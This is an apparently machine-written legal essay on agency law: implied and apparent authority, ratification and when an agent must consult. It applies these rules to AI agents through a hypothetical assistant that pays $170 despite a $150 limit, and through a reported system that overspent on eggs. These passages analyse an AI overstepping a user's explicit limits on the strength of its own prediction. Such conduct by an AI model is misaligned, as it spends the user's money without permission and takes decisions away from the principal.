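# Implied authority, the duty to consult and ratification in agency law, and their application to AI agents

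## How one person acts for another in law

Agency law is the body of rules that applies when one person acts for another. A building manager accepts a tenant for the owner, a lawyer settles a client's claim, or someone votes at an annual meeting for a shareholder who cannot attend. In each case, one person makes a commitment that another may have to keep. Judges in England and the United States built most of these rules case by case. The rules have a new use now that AI systems book travel and spend money for people, and some try to predict what a particular person would choose. Human assistants have always faced the question of when being sure what the boss wants gives them permission to act. The same question applies to AI systems, but their developers can sometimes measure how often the systems' guesses are right.

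The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) gives the usual American definition of agency in section 1.01. Agency arises when one person, the principal, "manifests assent" (shows agreement by words or conduct) to another person, the agent, acting for the principal and under the principal's control, and the agent accepts the role. The third party is whoever the agent deals with, such as a tenant, the other side in a lawsuit, or a company holding a meeting.

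Assent here means outward assent. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, illustrates this with Henry II of England, who asked aloud whether nobody would rid him of Thomas Becket. Four barons took this as a request and killed the archbishop. On Kleinberger's analysis, they acted as the king's agents even if he never meant to make a request, because they could reasonably interpret his words as one. Agency requires no payment and usually no paperwork. A friend who agrees to pass on late menu changes to a caterer is an agent for that errand. A dry cleaner's work benefits the customer, but the cleaner is not an agent because the cleaner has not agreed to act on the customer's behalf and under the customer's control.

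Control separates agents from others who look after someone's interests. A trustee acts for a beneficiary but does not take the beneficiary's orders. An agent has to follow the principal's instructions, even if the principal changes them halfway through. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes the agent as an extension of the principal rather than a substitute who decides what would be best for someone. She recounts that the US Supreme Court relied on the definition of agency in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). The sponsors of a California ballot measure against same-sex marriage wanted to defend it on appeal as agents of the state. The Court refused, partly because the sponsors answered to no one and owed the people of California no duty of loyalty.

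Restatements are written by the American Law Institute, a private organization founded in 1923 to clarify American law. They have numbered sections and rules in bold type, like a statute, but no legislature enacts them. In a guide to its publications, the American Law Institute (2025) explains that it writes Restatements mainly for courts, and that they set out the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it. The second option gives the drafters some choice. According to The ALI Adviser, the Institute's blog, they may reject the rule that most courts follow if they say so and explain why.

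Restatements therefore bind nobody by themselves, but courts rely on them heavily. *Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022) counted nearly 10,000 court decisions citing them, from every US jurisdiction, and complained that judges too often parse them as if they were legislation. In 2015 Justice Antonin Scalia called the modern ones "of questionable value". They still have high standing in agency law, where a federal appeals court has applied the third Restatement as the federal common law of agency, as the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* records. England has no equivalent, and *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) identifies a long-running treatise, now in its twenty-third edition, as the dominant reference there. A Restatement section is good evidence of what an American court will decide, but weaker evidence of what an English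 court will.

### Binding the principal and wronging the principal

When an agent does something the principal did not clearly order, asking whether the agent "had authority" combines two questions. One is whether the principal has to honor the deal with the third party, and the other is whether the agent has broken a duty to the principal and owes compensation. Kleinberger describes this as the difference between the *power* to bind and the *right* to bind. An agent with the right always has the power, but an agent can have the power without the right. In that case, the principal has to keep the bargain but can claim compensation from the agent for making it.

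Actual authority gives an agent both. An agent has it if, when acting, the agent sincerely and reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, based on what the principal has said or done. Whether the agent has this authority doesn't depend on what the third party knows. Some of it is express and some is implied, since principals rarely spell out every step.

The source of the belief matters as much as its accuracy. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, has an example about an assistant in a bike shop who reads in a trade magazine that shop owners typically want their assistants to fetch them coffee. The assistant gets the owner a $5 coffee and asks the seller to bill the owner. The suggested answer is that the assistant probably lacked actual authority, because the idea came from a magazine and not from the owner. The owner may well have wanted the coffee. (The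 text leaves open whether hiring someone as an assistant might itself be enough of a signal.)

Apparent authority depends on what the third party believes. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual and apparent authority both require a reasonable belief traceable to the principal, but differ in whose belief counts. Apparent authority arises when the third party learns of something the principal said or did and reasonably concludes that the agent has permission. The deal then binds the principal, whatever the principal told the agent in private.

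Kleinberger describes an art collector who writes to an auction house that a broker will bid for him. The broker has often bid more than $50,000 for this collector. This time the collector tells the broker, but not the auction house, to stop at $25,000 an item. If the broker buys a painting for $40,000, the collector has to pay, because the auction house has his letter and no way of knowing about the limit. The broker has no right to go past $25,000 and is answerable to the collector for doing so.

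The rule protects outsiders. If a private limit could undo a sale, auction houses would want to telephone the collector before accepting a large bid, and there would be little point in sending a broker. But the auction house's belief that the broker has authority must rest on something the collector said or did. If the collector had never written, and the broker had simply announced that he was bidding for the collector without limit, the auction house could not hold the collector to the $40,000, however convincing the broker was. The belief must also be reasonable. A letter about bidding at one auction would not make it reasonable to believe that the broker could sell the collector's house.

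Apparent authority can outlast permission as well. If the collector dismisses the broker and forgets to tell the auction house, the broker can still bind the collector until the auction house has reason to think the broker no longer has authority. Many American courts also require the third party to have relied on the appearance of authority to its detriment. The Restatement has no such requirement, and Kleinberger doubts that the difference matters much in practice, since a third party who lost nothing has little reason to sue.

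Ratification occurs when a principal learns what an agent did without authority and adopts it. Courts then treat the act as if the agent had been authorized all along. Ratification also tends to clear the agent of liability for the act, but DeMott, in *Ratification*, explains that this has exceptions because a principal may adopt a bad deal only because backing out would cost even more, and it would be unfair to treat that as forgiving the agent.

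If the agent had no authority of any kind and the principal does not ratify the act, the principal owes the third party nothing. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority* (2016), part of a collection of principles of international commercial law, has the same rule. The third party may still have a claim against the agent personally for breach of the warranty of authority, as Singapore Law Watch notes. An agent who deals in the principal's name in effect promises that they have the authority to do so.

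| Basis for the act | Does it bind the principal to the third party? | Has the agent breached a duty to the principal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual authority | Yes | Not by going beyond authority, though the agent may still have been careless or disloyal |
| Apparent authority only | Yes | Yes, if the actor was the principal's agent and overstepped |
| Ratification | Yes, as if authorized from the start | Yes at the time, but ratification usually releases the agent |
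| None of these | No | Yes, if the actor was the principal's agent and overstepped |

The right-hand column is stricter than it may look. DeMott points out that an agent who exceeds actual authority breaches a duty even when doing so unwittingly, and that many who do so are mistaken. However, under the definition of actual authority, an agent who misreads the principal *reasonably* still has actual authority and so has not exceeded it. Whether a mistaken agent is in breach therefore depends largely on whether the agent's reading was reasonable.

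Agents also owe a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which requires them to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency. An agent may not take a secret commission from the third party, deal with the principal on behalf of the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for private ends. The principal can consent to such conduct, but only for a specific transaction or a foreseeable type of transaction, and only after the agent has disclosed the material facts. DeMott treats loyalty as part of what agency is, so that a relationship in which nobody owes it is not agency. The Restatement separately lists the duties to stay within actual authority and to obey lawful instructions. A loyal motive does not excuse a breach of these duties, so an agent who knowingly exceeds a spending limit for the principal's own good is still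 in breach, unless the principal's words or conduct left room to spend more.

### Software that acts and software that predicts

A software delegate is an AI system that takes actions with outside effects for a user. The industry calls such systems AI agents, a name easily confused with the legal term "agent". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes them as software that perceives its surroundings, reasons, and acts autonomously to carry out a user's instructions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* lists shopping and booking travel among the tasks they do with minimal human oversight. *AI Agents are not ready* gives a typical request: book a flight that lands before a daughter's recital, and move the dentist appointment if the two clash. The user states the goal and leaves much of the rest to the system.

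Delegating a task to an AI agent does not always go well. Desai and Riedl cite a February 2025 *Washington Post* article about an OpenAI system that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Kolt (2026) sees familiar agency problems in these systems, including discretion, loyalty, and the agent knowing things the principal does not. Desai and Riedl agree that agency law provides a useful list of harms to avoid, but they would not apply it directly to software. In a textbook, Kleinberger denies that a computer program can be an agent in law.

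A preference model predicts what a particular person would choose or approve. Much of the current research is on "digital twins", language models that answer new questions as one individual would. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses a dataset in which more than two thousand people each answered 500 questions for the model to learn from and 88 more for it to predict. People do not always give the same answers twice, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a score that divides a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency when asked again two weeks later. A score of 1.0 means that the twin matches the person's answers as well as the person does.

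High accuracy can mislead, however. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models on personality questionnaires and found that a model can have a low average error while mostly reproducing how people in general answer. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception. A model that mostly reproduces general answers is in roughly the same position as the assistant with the trade magazine.

### Ana's train ticket

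Ana tells her assistant, "Book my train to the client meeting, under $150." The client then moves the meeting by a day. The only suitable fare for the new day is $170, and Ana is on a flight and can't be reached. The assistant buys the ticket with her card. Ana lands, finds the ticket in her inbox, and uses it to travel to the meeting.

The railway is the third party here, and it needs to know whether it can keep the $170. Ana needs to know whether she has a complaint against the assistant, perhaps for $20 and perhaps for the whole fare. If the assistant is human, both answers depend first on whether the assistant could infer permission to pay $170. Ana plainly wanted to get to the meeting, but she also named a limit of $150. She named it before anyone knew that the date would change, so it is unclear whether she meant it as a ceiling or as a guess at what a ticket costs.

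The assistant could have waited for Ana to land and asked her, at the risk of losing the only fare that worked. Did it have to ask first, and does it matter that she could not have answered? Ana may have approved the purchase by using the ticket, or she may have used it only because she had a meeting in an hour and no other way to get there. If she did approve it, the approval might cover only her dealings with the railway, or it might also end any complaint against the assistant.

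Now suppose the assistant is a software delegate with two years of Ana's email and a preference model that estimates a 97% chance of her agreeing to the $170 fare. A human assistant who had worked with her that long might feel just as sure. May the software treat the prediction as permission when Ana never said anything about paying more? If it should have asked, who failed in that duty, given that a program has no money to pay her back? It is also unclear whether Ana, when she boards the train, is adopting somebody else's act or just completing a purchase that was hers from the start.

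## How an agent infers authority from what the principal wants

Ana set a limit of $150, and her assistant paid $170 for a ticket. She never said the assistant could go higher, so any actual authority to buy that ticket has to be implied. American law treats implied authority like any other actual authority, with no separate test, and three sections of the Restatement cover it.

Under section 3.01, a principal creates actual authority through a manifestation that the agent reasonably understands as assent to the agent's acting on the principal's behalf. For an act to be authorized, section 2.01, which Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* reproduces, requires a manifestation by the principal and an actual, reasonable belief based on it, both in place when the agent acts. Under section 2.02, the authority covers acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, as well as acts "necessary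 or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency*. Both depend on the agent's reasonable understanding.

### Taking the test apart

The principal's manifestation has to reach the agent. A wish that the principal keeps private gives no authority, and a letter granting permission does not authorize what the agent does before it arrives. This rule also protects the agent, because a principal's private decision to reduce the agent's powers has no effect until the agent has some way of knowing about it.

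The agent must also actually hold the belief. In a Restatement illustration that Open Casebook uses as an exercise, a photographer lets her business manager endorse and deposit checks from publishers. Based on what the photographer has told her, the manager believes she may do only that. A magazine sends a check with a term printed on the back under which endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine, and the manager endorses it. Under the Restatement, she had no actual authority to release the claims. It doesn't matter whether another manager could have read the photographer's instructions more broadly.

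Section 2.02(2) defines when an agent's reading of the principal's wishes is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs, even if nobody else would use the words that way. An assistant who knows that the boss says "coffee" for any hot drink can buy her a tea. If the agent doesn't know, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words in context, including the facts of which the agent has notice and the agent's fiduciary duty to the principal. In an Open Casebook example, an assistant who is asked for a cup of coffee buys a $12,000 Italian espresso machine on the owner's account. The assistant probably had no authority to do so, even if they sincerely believed the owner would enjoy it.

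Section 2.02(3) applies a similar standard to the principal's objectives. The agent's understanding of them has to fit what the principal has said or done and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances in which the agency began. An agent can't assume that the principal has a goal just because it would be wise to have it.

The test is whether the agent's reading of the principal's wishes was reasonable when the agent decided how to act. The principal's later reaction, whether dismayed or pleased, does not change whether the agent had authority at that moment, although the principal may still ratify an unauthorized act.

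### Necessary steps and custom

Most implied authority covers routine steps. In another of Open Casebook's examples, a driver who has to take a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, but not a gaming system. The reason, according to comment d to section 2.02 as quoted in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), is that a principal who wants something done naturally also wants the agent to take the necessary steps and to go about it "in the usual and ordinary way". Desai and Riedl imagine a user who asks a software delegate for two weeks in Bora Bora with "some beach time but also some cool experiences". A human travel agent given that request would have implied authority to book the airport transfer.

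But a necessary step can take away something that matters to the principal. In *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*, the case in which the Eleventh Circuit quoted comment d, homeowners had hired roofers to buy and install shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms of sale on the packaging, including a clause that sent any dispute to arbitration instead of a court. The roofers opened the packages, but the court still held the homeowners to the clause, because accepting the terms was incidental to buying the shingles and reasonably necessary for getting them.

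Disputes over implied authority are often entirely about how much a task requires. In *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), migrant workers brought claims against a chicken-processing plant in Ohio. The plant had high turnover and an unwritten agreement with a labor agency, America's Tempcorps, to recruit workers in Texas, according to Lexplug's *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio, Inc*, a summary for law students. The agency also handled housing and transport for the recruits. Judge William Wayne Justice found that it had implied authority to do so, which made the plant answerable for the arrangements. *Chapter 3-11 Agency Actions*, a guide to Texas's rules, defines implied authority as whatever is "proper, usual and necessary" for exercising an agent's express authority. Housing and transport fit that definition because a worker who moves from Texas to Ohio for a job needs somewhere to live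 and a way to get to the plant.

Eight years later a federal appeals court reached a different result on fairly similar facts. Easterbrook (2007), in *Reyes v. Remington Hybrid*, described a recruiter named Zarate who persuaded two families to travel from Texas to Indiana to work in a seed company's corn fields. He promised them free housing and six to eight weeks of work at 72 hours a week or more. They got dilapidated, overcrowded rooms and about 20 hours a week. The court held that Zarate had no actual authority to make either promise for the company. Easterbrook accepted that an agent may make the ancillary arrangements that are normal for the task, but the workers had not argued that free housing was necessary or that recruiters commonly guarantee hours. More importantly, the company's contract with Zarate denied him any power to promise housing, whereas the agreement in Castillo was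 unwritten and the court could fill it in from what the job required. The company in Reyes was still liable for the workers' unpaid wages under a federal statute that made it their joint employer.

An auctioneer may accept bids for the seller, even if the seller never mentioned bids, because auctioneers customarily do so. The bike-shop assistant with the trade magazine also relied on a fact about what people in general want, but probably had no authority to buy the coffee. The difference is that the seller asked the auctioneer to sell the goods, and custom shows what such a request normally includes. The bike-shop owner had made no comparable request for the assistant to interpret. Section 2.02(2) expressly allows outside facts as context for interpreting a principal's manifestation, but they can't replace the manifestation itself.

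### What the principal has let pass before

What a principal has allowed before is often the strongest evidence of what they will allow now. In *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* (Howard, 1990), the court had to decide whether Sam Hogan, who had worked for half an hour, was an employee of a Kentucky church. The church's elders had hired his brother Bill to paint the building. Bill worked alone until he reached the baptistry, which was high and difficult to paint, and then decided he needed help. The church had let him hire Sam on earlier jobs. This time the elders had agreed among themselves that any helper should be Gary Petty, another church member, but nobody told Bill that he had to use Petty. An elder discussed Petty with him and apparently said that Petty was hard to reach. Bill hired Sam, who fell and broke his arm when a leg of the ladder broke.

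The Kentucky Court of Appeals held that Bill had implied authority to hire Sam, who could therefore claim workers' compensation. The court gave most weight to past practice but also relied on the nature of the job, since one person could not paint the interior alone. The elders' plan to hire Petty made no difference because no one had told Bill that it was a requirement.

The opinion defines implied authority as authority that the principal "actually intended the agent to possess". On that definition the church should arguably have won, because its elders intended Bill to hire Petty. But the court then applied a test much closer to the Restatement's and looked at what Bill reasonably believed. It also mentioned that the church treasurer later paid for Sam's half hour of work and that denying the hiring would be unfair to Sam, but neither point shows what Bill had reason to believe when he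 hired his brother. The payment looks more like ratification, and Sam's reliance is relevant to apparent authority. There were also reasons to doubt that the old practice still held, because since the earlier jobs the church had moved from congregational government to government by elders, and Sam had left the church. The court mentioned both changes but gave them no weight in its reasoning.

English judges reach similar results by interpreting an agreement between principal and agent instead of testing the agent's belief. The leading case is *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead*. Brayhead, a public electronics company, was taking over a struggling company, Perdio. Perdio's chairman, Lord Suirdale, had personally guaranteed a £50,000 loan to Perdio and lent it money himself. Brayhead's chairman, Mr. Richards, signed letters promising that Brayhead would cover his losses. Perdio went into liquidation,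 Lord Suirdale paid the £50,000, and Brayhead argued that Richards had never had authority to sign the letters.

In *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1967), Lord Denning found that Richards had authority "implied from the conduct of the parties and the circumstances of the case", though he agreed that the board had given Richards no express authority and that being chairman did not carry the necessary power. Richards had been running the company as its managing director without holding the title. He sometimes made large deals and reported them to the board only afterwards, and the board went along with it. Another judge added that the letters, though "large and hazardous", fell within Brayhead's business of taking over and operating companies. A third quoted an earlier judgment in which Lord Justice Diplock named trade usage and the parties' course of business as sources of actual authority.

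The Federal Court of Australia applied the case in *Cambridge Gulf Holdings NL v CLC Corporation* (1998). Brian Conway, the executive chairman of a diamond company, was trying to rescue a share placement after a subscriber dropped out. He promised a new investor ten million of the company's shares over the telephone as a "sweetener". The company later refused to deliver them, and the trial judge awarded $5.6 million plus interest. The appeal judges agreed that Conway had implied actual authority, since the board did not really run the company and had let him handle the rescue.

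The company's lawyers pointed to board minutes in which Conway asked his fellow directors to "confirm the support" he had agreed to provide. They argued that he would not have asked if he already had authority. The court thought that he was reporting a deal he had already made, to which nobody objected. Conway had also signed some earlier contracts without prior approval, but the court did not base its decision on them. They were elaborate written agreements made in the course of the company's old exploration business.

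That caution seems right. Howard likewise looked for past conduct that allowed the agent to use "similar powers". If a board lets its chairman sign exploration contracts, that is some evidence that he may sign others, but weaker evidence that he may give away ten million shares over the telephone.

### Known preferences and the duty of loyalty

An agent may know much about what the principal likes without having received instructions about it. DeMott explains the effect of this knowledge using examples about a menagerie owner whose agent buys and sells animals.

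If the owner of a menagerie tells an agent, "Buy no more horses," the agent has no authority to buy one, even if the agent finds an excellent horse at half price and is convinced, perhaps rightly, that the menagerie needs it. Section 2.02 protects an agent's reasonable reading of what the owner wants, but not the agent's judgment about what would be good for the owner.

A pony is less clear, and the agent should consider why the owner gave the instruction. If the stables are full, a pony is no better than a horse. If the owner is tired of horses and wants more exotic animals, a zebra may be fine. An agent who buys a pony because it is technically not a horse is reading the instruction as an opponent in a lawsuit would. Two businesses may each read a contract between them to their own advantage, but an agent owes the principal loyalty and so has to look for the meaning the principal had in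 mind. This is why section 2.02(2) counts fiduciary duty as part of the context.

In another example, the agent has discretion to spend $100,000 on animals for the owner's menagerie and spends part of it on cobras. The grant's wording covers any animal that a menagerie might keep, but if the agent knows that the owner can't stand snakes, the agent also knows that the owner did not mean cobras. Discretion lets the agent choose only among things that the owner might want, so it is no defense that cobras draw crowds or that the agent honestly expected the owner to come to like them.

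A harder example is an owner who has an animal to sell and would slightly rather sell it to one buyer than to another. If the two offers are equal, the agent has to sell to the buyer the owner favors, even if the agent thinks the other buyer is more deserving. A slight preference is one the owner would give up for less, but the decision is still the owner's. If the other buyer offers $5,000 more, the owner may well be happy to give up the preference, and an agent who reasonably concludes this from what the owner has said and done is following the owner's wishes. If the agent is unsure which buyer the owner would choose, the instruction is ambiguous, and the rules on when to ask apply.

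A principal's known preferences narrow an agent's authority more readily than they widen it. If an owner is known to hate snakes, an agent authorized to buy animals for that owner has no authority to buy a cobra. But an employee whose job is to feed the animals does not gain authority to buy a snake just because the owner is known to love them.

### Acts with serious consequences of their own

Some acts are so serious for the principal that a reasonable agent should doubt whether even a broad grant of authority covers them. Comment h to section 2.02, which Kentucky's highest court quotes in *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc.*, lists three kinds: crimes and torts, acts with no prospect of economic advantage for the principal, and lawful acts whose legal consequences are "significant and separate from the transaction specifically directed by the principal". Another of the Restatement's illustrations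 fits the third kind. A family authorizes one member to settle a lawsuit with a company that cuts timber on the family's land. The authority to settle does not by itself include authority to give the company the land.

Ping shows how little authority a broad grant may give. Alma Duncan signed a power of attorney that let her daughter, Donna Ping, do "any, all, and every act and thing whatsoever requisite and necessary" on her behalf. Under its terms, the document was to be construed liberally, and the specific powers it listed, over property and medical care, did not limit the general one. After Mrs. Duncan had a stroke, her daughter moved her to a nursing home and signed the admission papers without reading them. One was an agreement to arbitrate all disputes, with a heading stating that it was not a condition of admission. Mrs. Duncan died about six months later, and her daughter sued the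 home for negligence.

The court held that Ms. Ping had no authority to sign the arbitration agreement. General words in a power of attorney take their scope from the document's main business, in this case Mrs. Duncan's property and medical care. The court doubted that Ms. Ping believed her authority covered every decision on her mother's behalf, and it doubted that such a belief would have been reasonable, so the nursing home failed on both points.

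California's Supreme Court reached the same result in Jenkins (2024), *Harrod v. Country Oaks Partners, LLC*, where a nephew had authority to make his uncle's "health care decisions". He could choose the nursing home but could not sign its separate, optional arbitration agreement, because signing it was not a health care decision. Some of the state's lower courts had held the opposite, reasoning that such agreements were part of the process of making health care decisions. According to the Arkansas Court of Appeals, most state courts that have considered the question now agree with *Harrod*.

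The homeowners in Dye also lost the right to sue, yet their roofers did have authority. The likely explanation is that nobody could buy those shingles without accepting the terms on the packaging, whereas Mrs. Duncan could have moved into the nursing home without giving up her right to sue. Giving up that right did not help her get what she wanted from the admission, so it was hard to call the agreement incidental to it.

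The nursing home's side had also described the agent's role in the admission in very general terms, but the Arkansas court was not persuaded that someone trying to prove agency could escape the limit by moving to "a greater level of abstraction". Almost any act serves the principal's goals if those goals are described vaguely enough, so accepting the argument could have made the test useless. For example, an agent told to "fetch me a coffee" could justify buying an espresso machine if the instruction were redescribed as "keep me supplied with coffee".

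### When circumstances end authority

Authority can also end without a word from the principal. Under section 3.09, it ends as the principal and agent have agreed, for example on a fixed date, or when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. If the menagerie's owner tells the agent to order a month of hay for an elephant and the elephant dies before the agent does so, the agent should not buy the hay. Because the standard is what the agent *should* conclude, an agent who knows the elephant has died but doesn't think about the hay also loses the authority to buy it.

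A well-founded prediction that the principal would now say no can end an agent's authority, but a prediction that the principal would say yes creates authority under section 3.01 only if it rests on something the principal has said or done to express assent.

### Whether Ana's assistant could pay $170

Ana had asked for a train to the client meeting and set a price limit. Once the client moved the meeting, the assistant had to conclude that she no longer wanted a ticket for the original day, so any authority to buy one ended under section 3.09. The assistant still had authority to book a train for the new day, because the purpose of her request was to get her to the meeting, which was still going ahead. If a suitable fare had been available at $140, nobody would have questioned the purchase.

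Authority to do "necessary or incidental" acts fills the gaps that a principal leaves, and Ana left no gap about price, since a dollar limit is about as clear as instructions get. At $170, the assistant can argue that the limit was only a guess about another day's fares and that an extra $20 is not much compared with a missed meeting, and the errand did fail without the ticket. But to justify exceeding the limit, the assistant has to restate the request as "get me to the meeting", which would also cover a $900 taxi.

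Under section 2.02(2), the answer depends first on what the assistant knows about how Ana uses such limits. If it knows that her employer refunds train tickets only up to $150, it should read "under $150" as a ceiling. If the assistant has gone $10 or $20 over on earlier trips, and Ana saw the receipts and never objected, it is in much the same position as Bill Hogan or Mr. Richards and could reasonably read "under $150" as "about $150". That history would support buying a $170 ticket but not a $400 one. It also would not support signing Ana up for the railway's credit card to get a discount, since a credit agreement has legal consequences well beyond the trip.

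Without any such history, the assistant probably had no actual authority to pay $170. Ana's being on a plane affects whether the assistant had to ask her first and whether an emergency rule could help, but it doesn't change what her words meant.

The assistant's own state of mind also matters. If the assistant thought, "She wants me to buy this, even at $170," that is the kind of belief section 2.01 requires, and the remaining question is whether it was reasonable. An assistant who thought, "She said $150, but she'll forgive me," did not hold that kind of belief, because the assistant knew Ana hadn't given permission and only expected her to forgive the purchase.

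## When an agent must ask before acting

Unless earlier trips had shown that Ana's limits were approximate, her assistant probably had no authority to pay $170. An assistant who wasn't sure could have asked her, and sometimes the law requires an agent to ask. There is no single rule about when. "Duty to consult" is a label for several rules that courts and legislators developed for different problems, and each has its own trigger. An agent can take them in this order:

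1. Is the instruction clear, and can the agent carry it out? If so, the agent should do it and normally has nothing to ask.
2. Does the instruction have more than one fair reading? An agent with no reason to notice this may act in good faith on one of them. If the principal meant another, the principal bears the loss.
3. Should the agent notice the ambiguity? Then the agent has to ask what the principal meant, if there is time.
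4. Does the agent want to depart from a clear instruction? At common law the agent needs the principal's permission. German and Swiss law sometimes let an agent depart because the principal would approve, but the agent must still seek the principal's decision if there is time.
5. Can the principal answer in time? If not, an agent with an ambiguous instruction may act on the best reading of it, and a German or Swiss agent may act on a well-founded belief that the principal would approve. A common-law agent who wants to depart from a clear instruction has to fall back on the rules for emergencies.

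Throughout, the agent also has a duty to pass on information that the principal would want.

### Clear instructions

*Courcier v. Ritter*, an 1825 case in the Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, contains a very strict statement of the rule on clear instructions. In October 1812 Ritter, a Philadelphia merchant, sent forty bags of coffee to Courcier, a merchant in Bordeaux, and asked him to sell it "immediately on arrival" and send back a return cargo on the same ship. The ship had to put in at Bayonne instead and could not land the coffee until March 1813. War had depressed the market for colonial goods, and Courcier held the coffee in the hope of a better price. He eventually sold it for 1.17 francs a pound. Two Bayonne merchants testified that coffee had sold easily there for more than four francs in the months after the ship unloaded. The poor sale left Ritter owing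 money for the return cargo, and Courcier sued him for it.

Justice Bushrod Washington told the jury that an agent must obey a firm order even when events the principal did not foresee would make obedience ruinous. Courcier's lawyers had argued that such an order should give way, because nobody wants their property sold at a loss. Washington answered that a merchant knows wars and gluts happen, and can either give an agent discretion to deal with them or rely on his own judgment alone. If courts excused agents whenever circumstances changed, a principal could never be certain that he had given a firm order, and an agent would not know when it was safe to depart from one.

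Courcier also had evidence that other Bordeaux merchants were holding back their stock, and that he was doing the same with his own brother's coffee. Washington said that this might have mattered a great deal if Ritter had given Courcier discretion. Because Ritter had not, the jury only had to decide whether Courcier could have sold the coffee once it was ashore. It awarded Courcier $443, about what the lawyers had calculated he was owed if he had broken his orders, so he apparently bore the loss from waiting. On Washington's reasoning, Courcier would still have been in breach if prices had doubled, although Ritter would then have lost nothing.

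English courts are as strict with banks, which act as their customers' agents when they make payments. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded a couple to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned Fiona Philipp before each of the two transfers, and both times she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead. She later argued that the bank should have held back the payments because it had reason to suspect fraud. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank must promptly carry out a customer's clear instruction and need not consider "the wisdom or risks" of the payment. Unless its contract with the customer provides otherwise, a bank that refuses a payment because it believes the payment would involve it in wrongdoing must be right, and a reasonable belief is not enough.

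The position changes when the instruction comes from somebody who acts for the customer. If a company's chairman orders a payment and the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that he is stealing from the company, the bank must inquire before it pays. The UK Supreme Court explained that these inquiries keep the bank from making a payment that its customer, the company, has not authorized. Mrs. Philipp had given the order herself, so there was no doubt that it was hers. An agent who receives an instruction secondhand may therefore need to check whether it comes from the principal before interpreting it.

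### Ambiguities an agent can reasonably miss

Washington also said that if an order can fairly be read in two ways, the loss should fall on the person who wrote it, not the one who had to interpret it. The leading English authority on unclear orders is the House of Lords' decision in *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872). Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, ordered 500 tons of sugar within a price limit from commission agents in Mauritius. He added that fifty tons more or less did not matter if it helped them to get a suitable ship. The agents could find only about 390 tons within his limit and shipped that. Livingston refused it because he had wanted a single cargo of roughly 500 tons.

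The House of Lords decided for the agents, who had honestly and reasonably read the letter as allowing them to send what they could buy, so Livingston had to take the sugar. The judges who heard the case at its various stages disagreed about what the letter meant, which is some evidence that a merchant in Mauritius could reasonably have taken it either way.

The rule can also help the third party. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (Bertram, 1921), a case from Ceylon, a London merchant telegraphed his agent to get a seller of coconut oil to renew an expired offer. The agent thought he was also supposed to accept the renewed offer, and he did. The merchant had wanted only the renewal. The court held that the telegram could be read either way, that the agent had honestly acted on one reading, and that the seller could hold the merchant to the contract. The American definition of actual authority gives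 the same result because it protects an agent's reasonable misreading.

An agent's reading of instructions can be fair even if the evidence suggests that the principal meant something else, as it did in *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (Supreme Court of Colorado, 1935). A Wyoming savings association was lending $3,000 on a property in Colorado, where Smith's company was its agent. Smith was to use part of the loan to pay overdue taxes and city charges for paving and a storm sewer. The association's letters about this were confused. With the last one, it sent a check for $551.60, which it said should pay the city charges "in full" and also settle an old tax debt.

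By then the old debt, with later taxes added, had grown to $421.72. Smith paid that and used the rest for the current installments of the paving and sewer charges. The borrower later defaulted, and the association did not recover its whole loan from the property. It sued Smith and his company for not using the money as instructed, and won a little over $500 at trial. The Supreme Court of Colorado reversed the judgment and left the loss with the association. The letters were ambiguous, and Smith had followed the usual Colorado practice of not paying installments before they fall due.

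The court thought the association could not possibly have believed that $551.60 would pay for everything. But that is exactly the sum of the full balances for paving ($345.84) and the sewer ($90.86) and the original amount of the old tax debt ($114.90). The association probably wanted all three paid off and had not realized how much the tax debt had grown.

This makes the case harder than the opinion suggests. An agent has a fairly good reason to write back when a check can't cover what's requested in the accompanying letter. Smith's best defense is that he had already told the association, months earlier, that he would pay the charges falling due in 1931. He repeated the gist of it in September, just before the check came, and nobody corrected him.

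### Ambiguities an agent should notice

A principal who writes careless instructions should bear the loss if the agent had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. But an agent who can see the problem might prevent the loss by asking. Section 44 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, the 1958 predecessor of the current Restatement, therefore limits the older rule. An agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act and must get clearer instructions.

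The Arizona Court of Appeals applied that section in *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970). William Gardenhire and his former wife had sold some land for $18,000, mostly payable in monthly installments of $200, which a title company collected. Gardenhire instructed the company to pay his share of each installment to his former wife to support their three children, and kept the right to stop the payments on sixty days' notice. In 1963 the buyers paid off the remaining $9,749.31 in one payment, and the company sent the money to the former wife. A year later Gardenhire discovered that the children were in foster care and tried to cancel the arrangement, but the money had already been paid out.

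The company won at trial, but the appeal court reversed the decision because the company should have contacted Gardenhire before paying out the lump sum. His letter was clear enough while the buyers paid in installments. It became ambiguous when they paid early, because child support is normally paid monthly, but the letter also made it possible that Gardenhire would never receive anything from the sale. The opinion does not discuss his right to cancel, but that right seems like the strongest reason to ask him. With monthly payments, he could have stopped the money when he learned about the foster homes.

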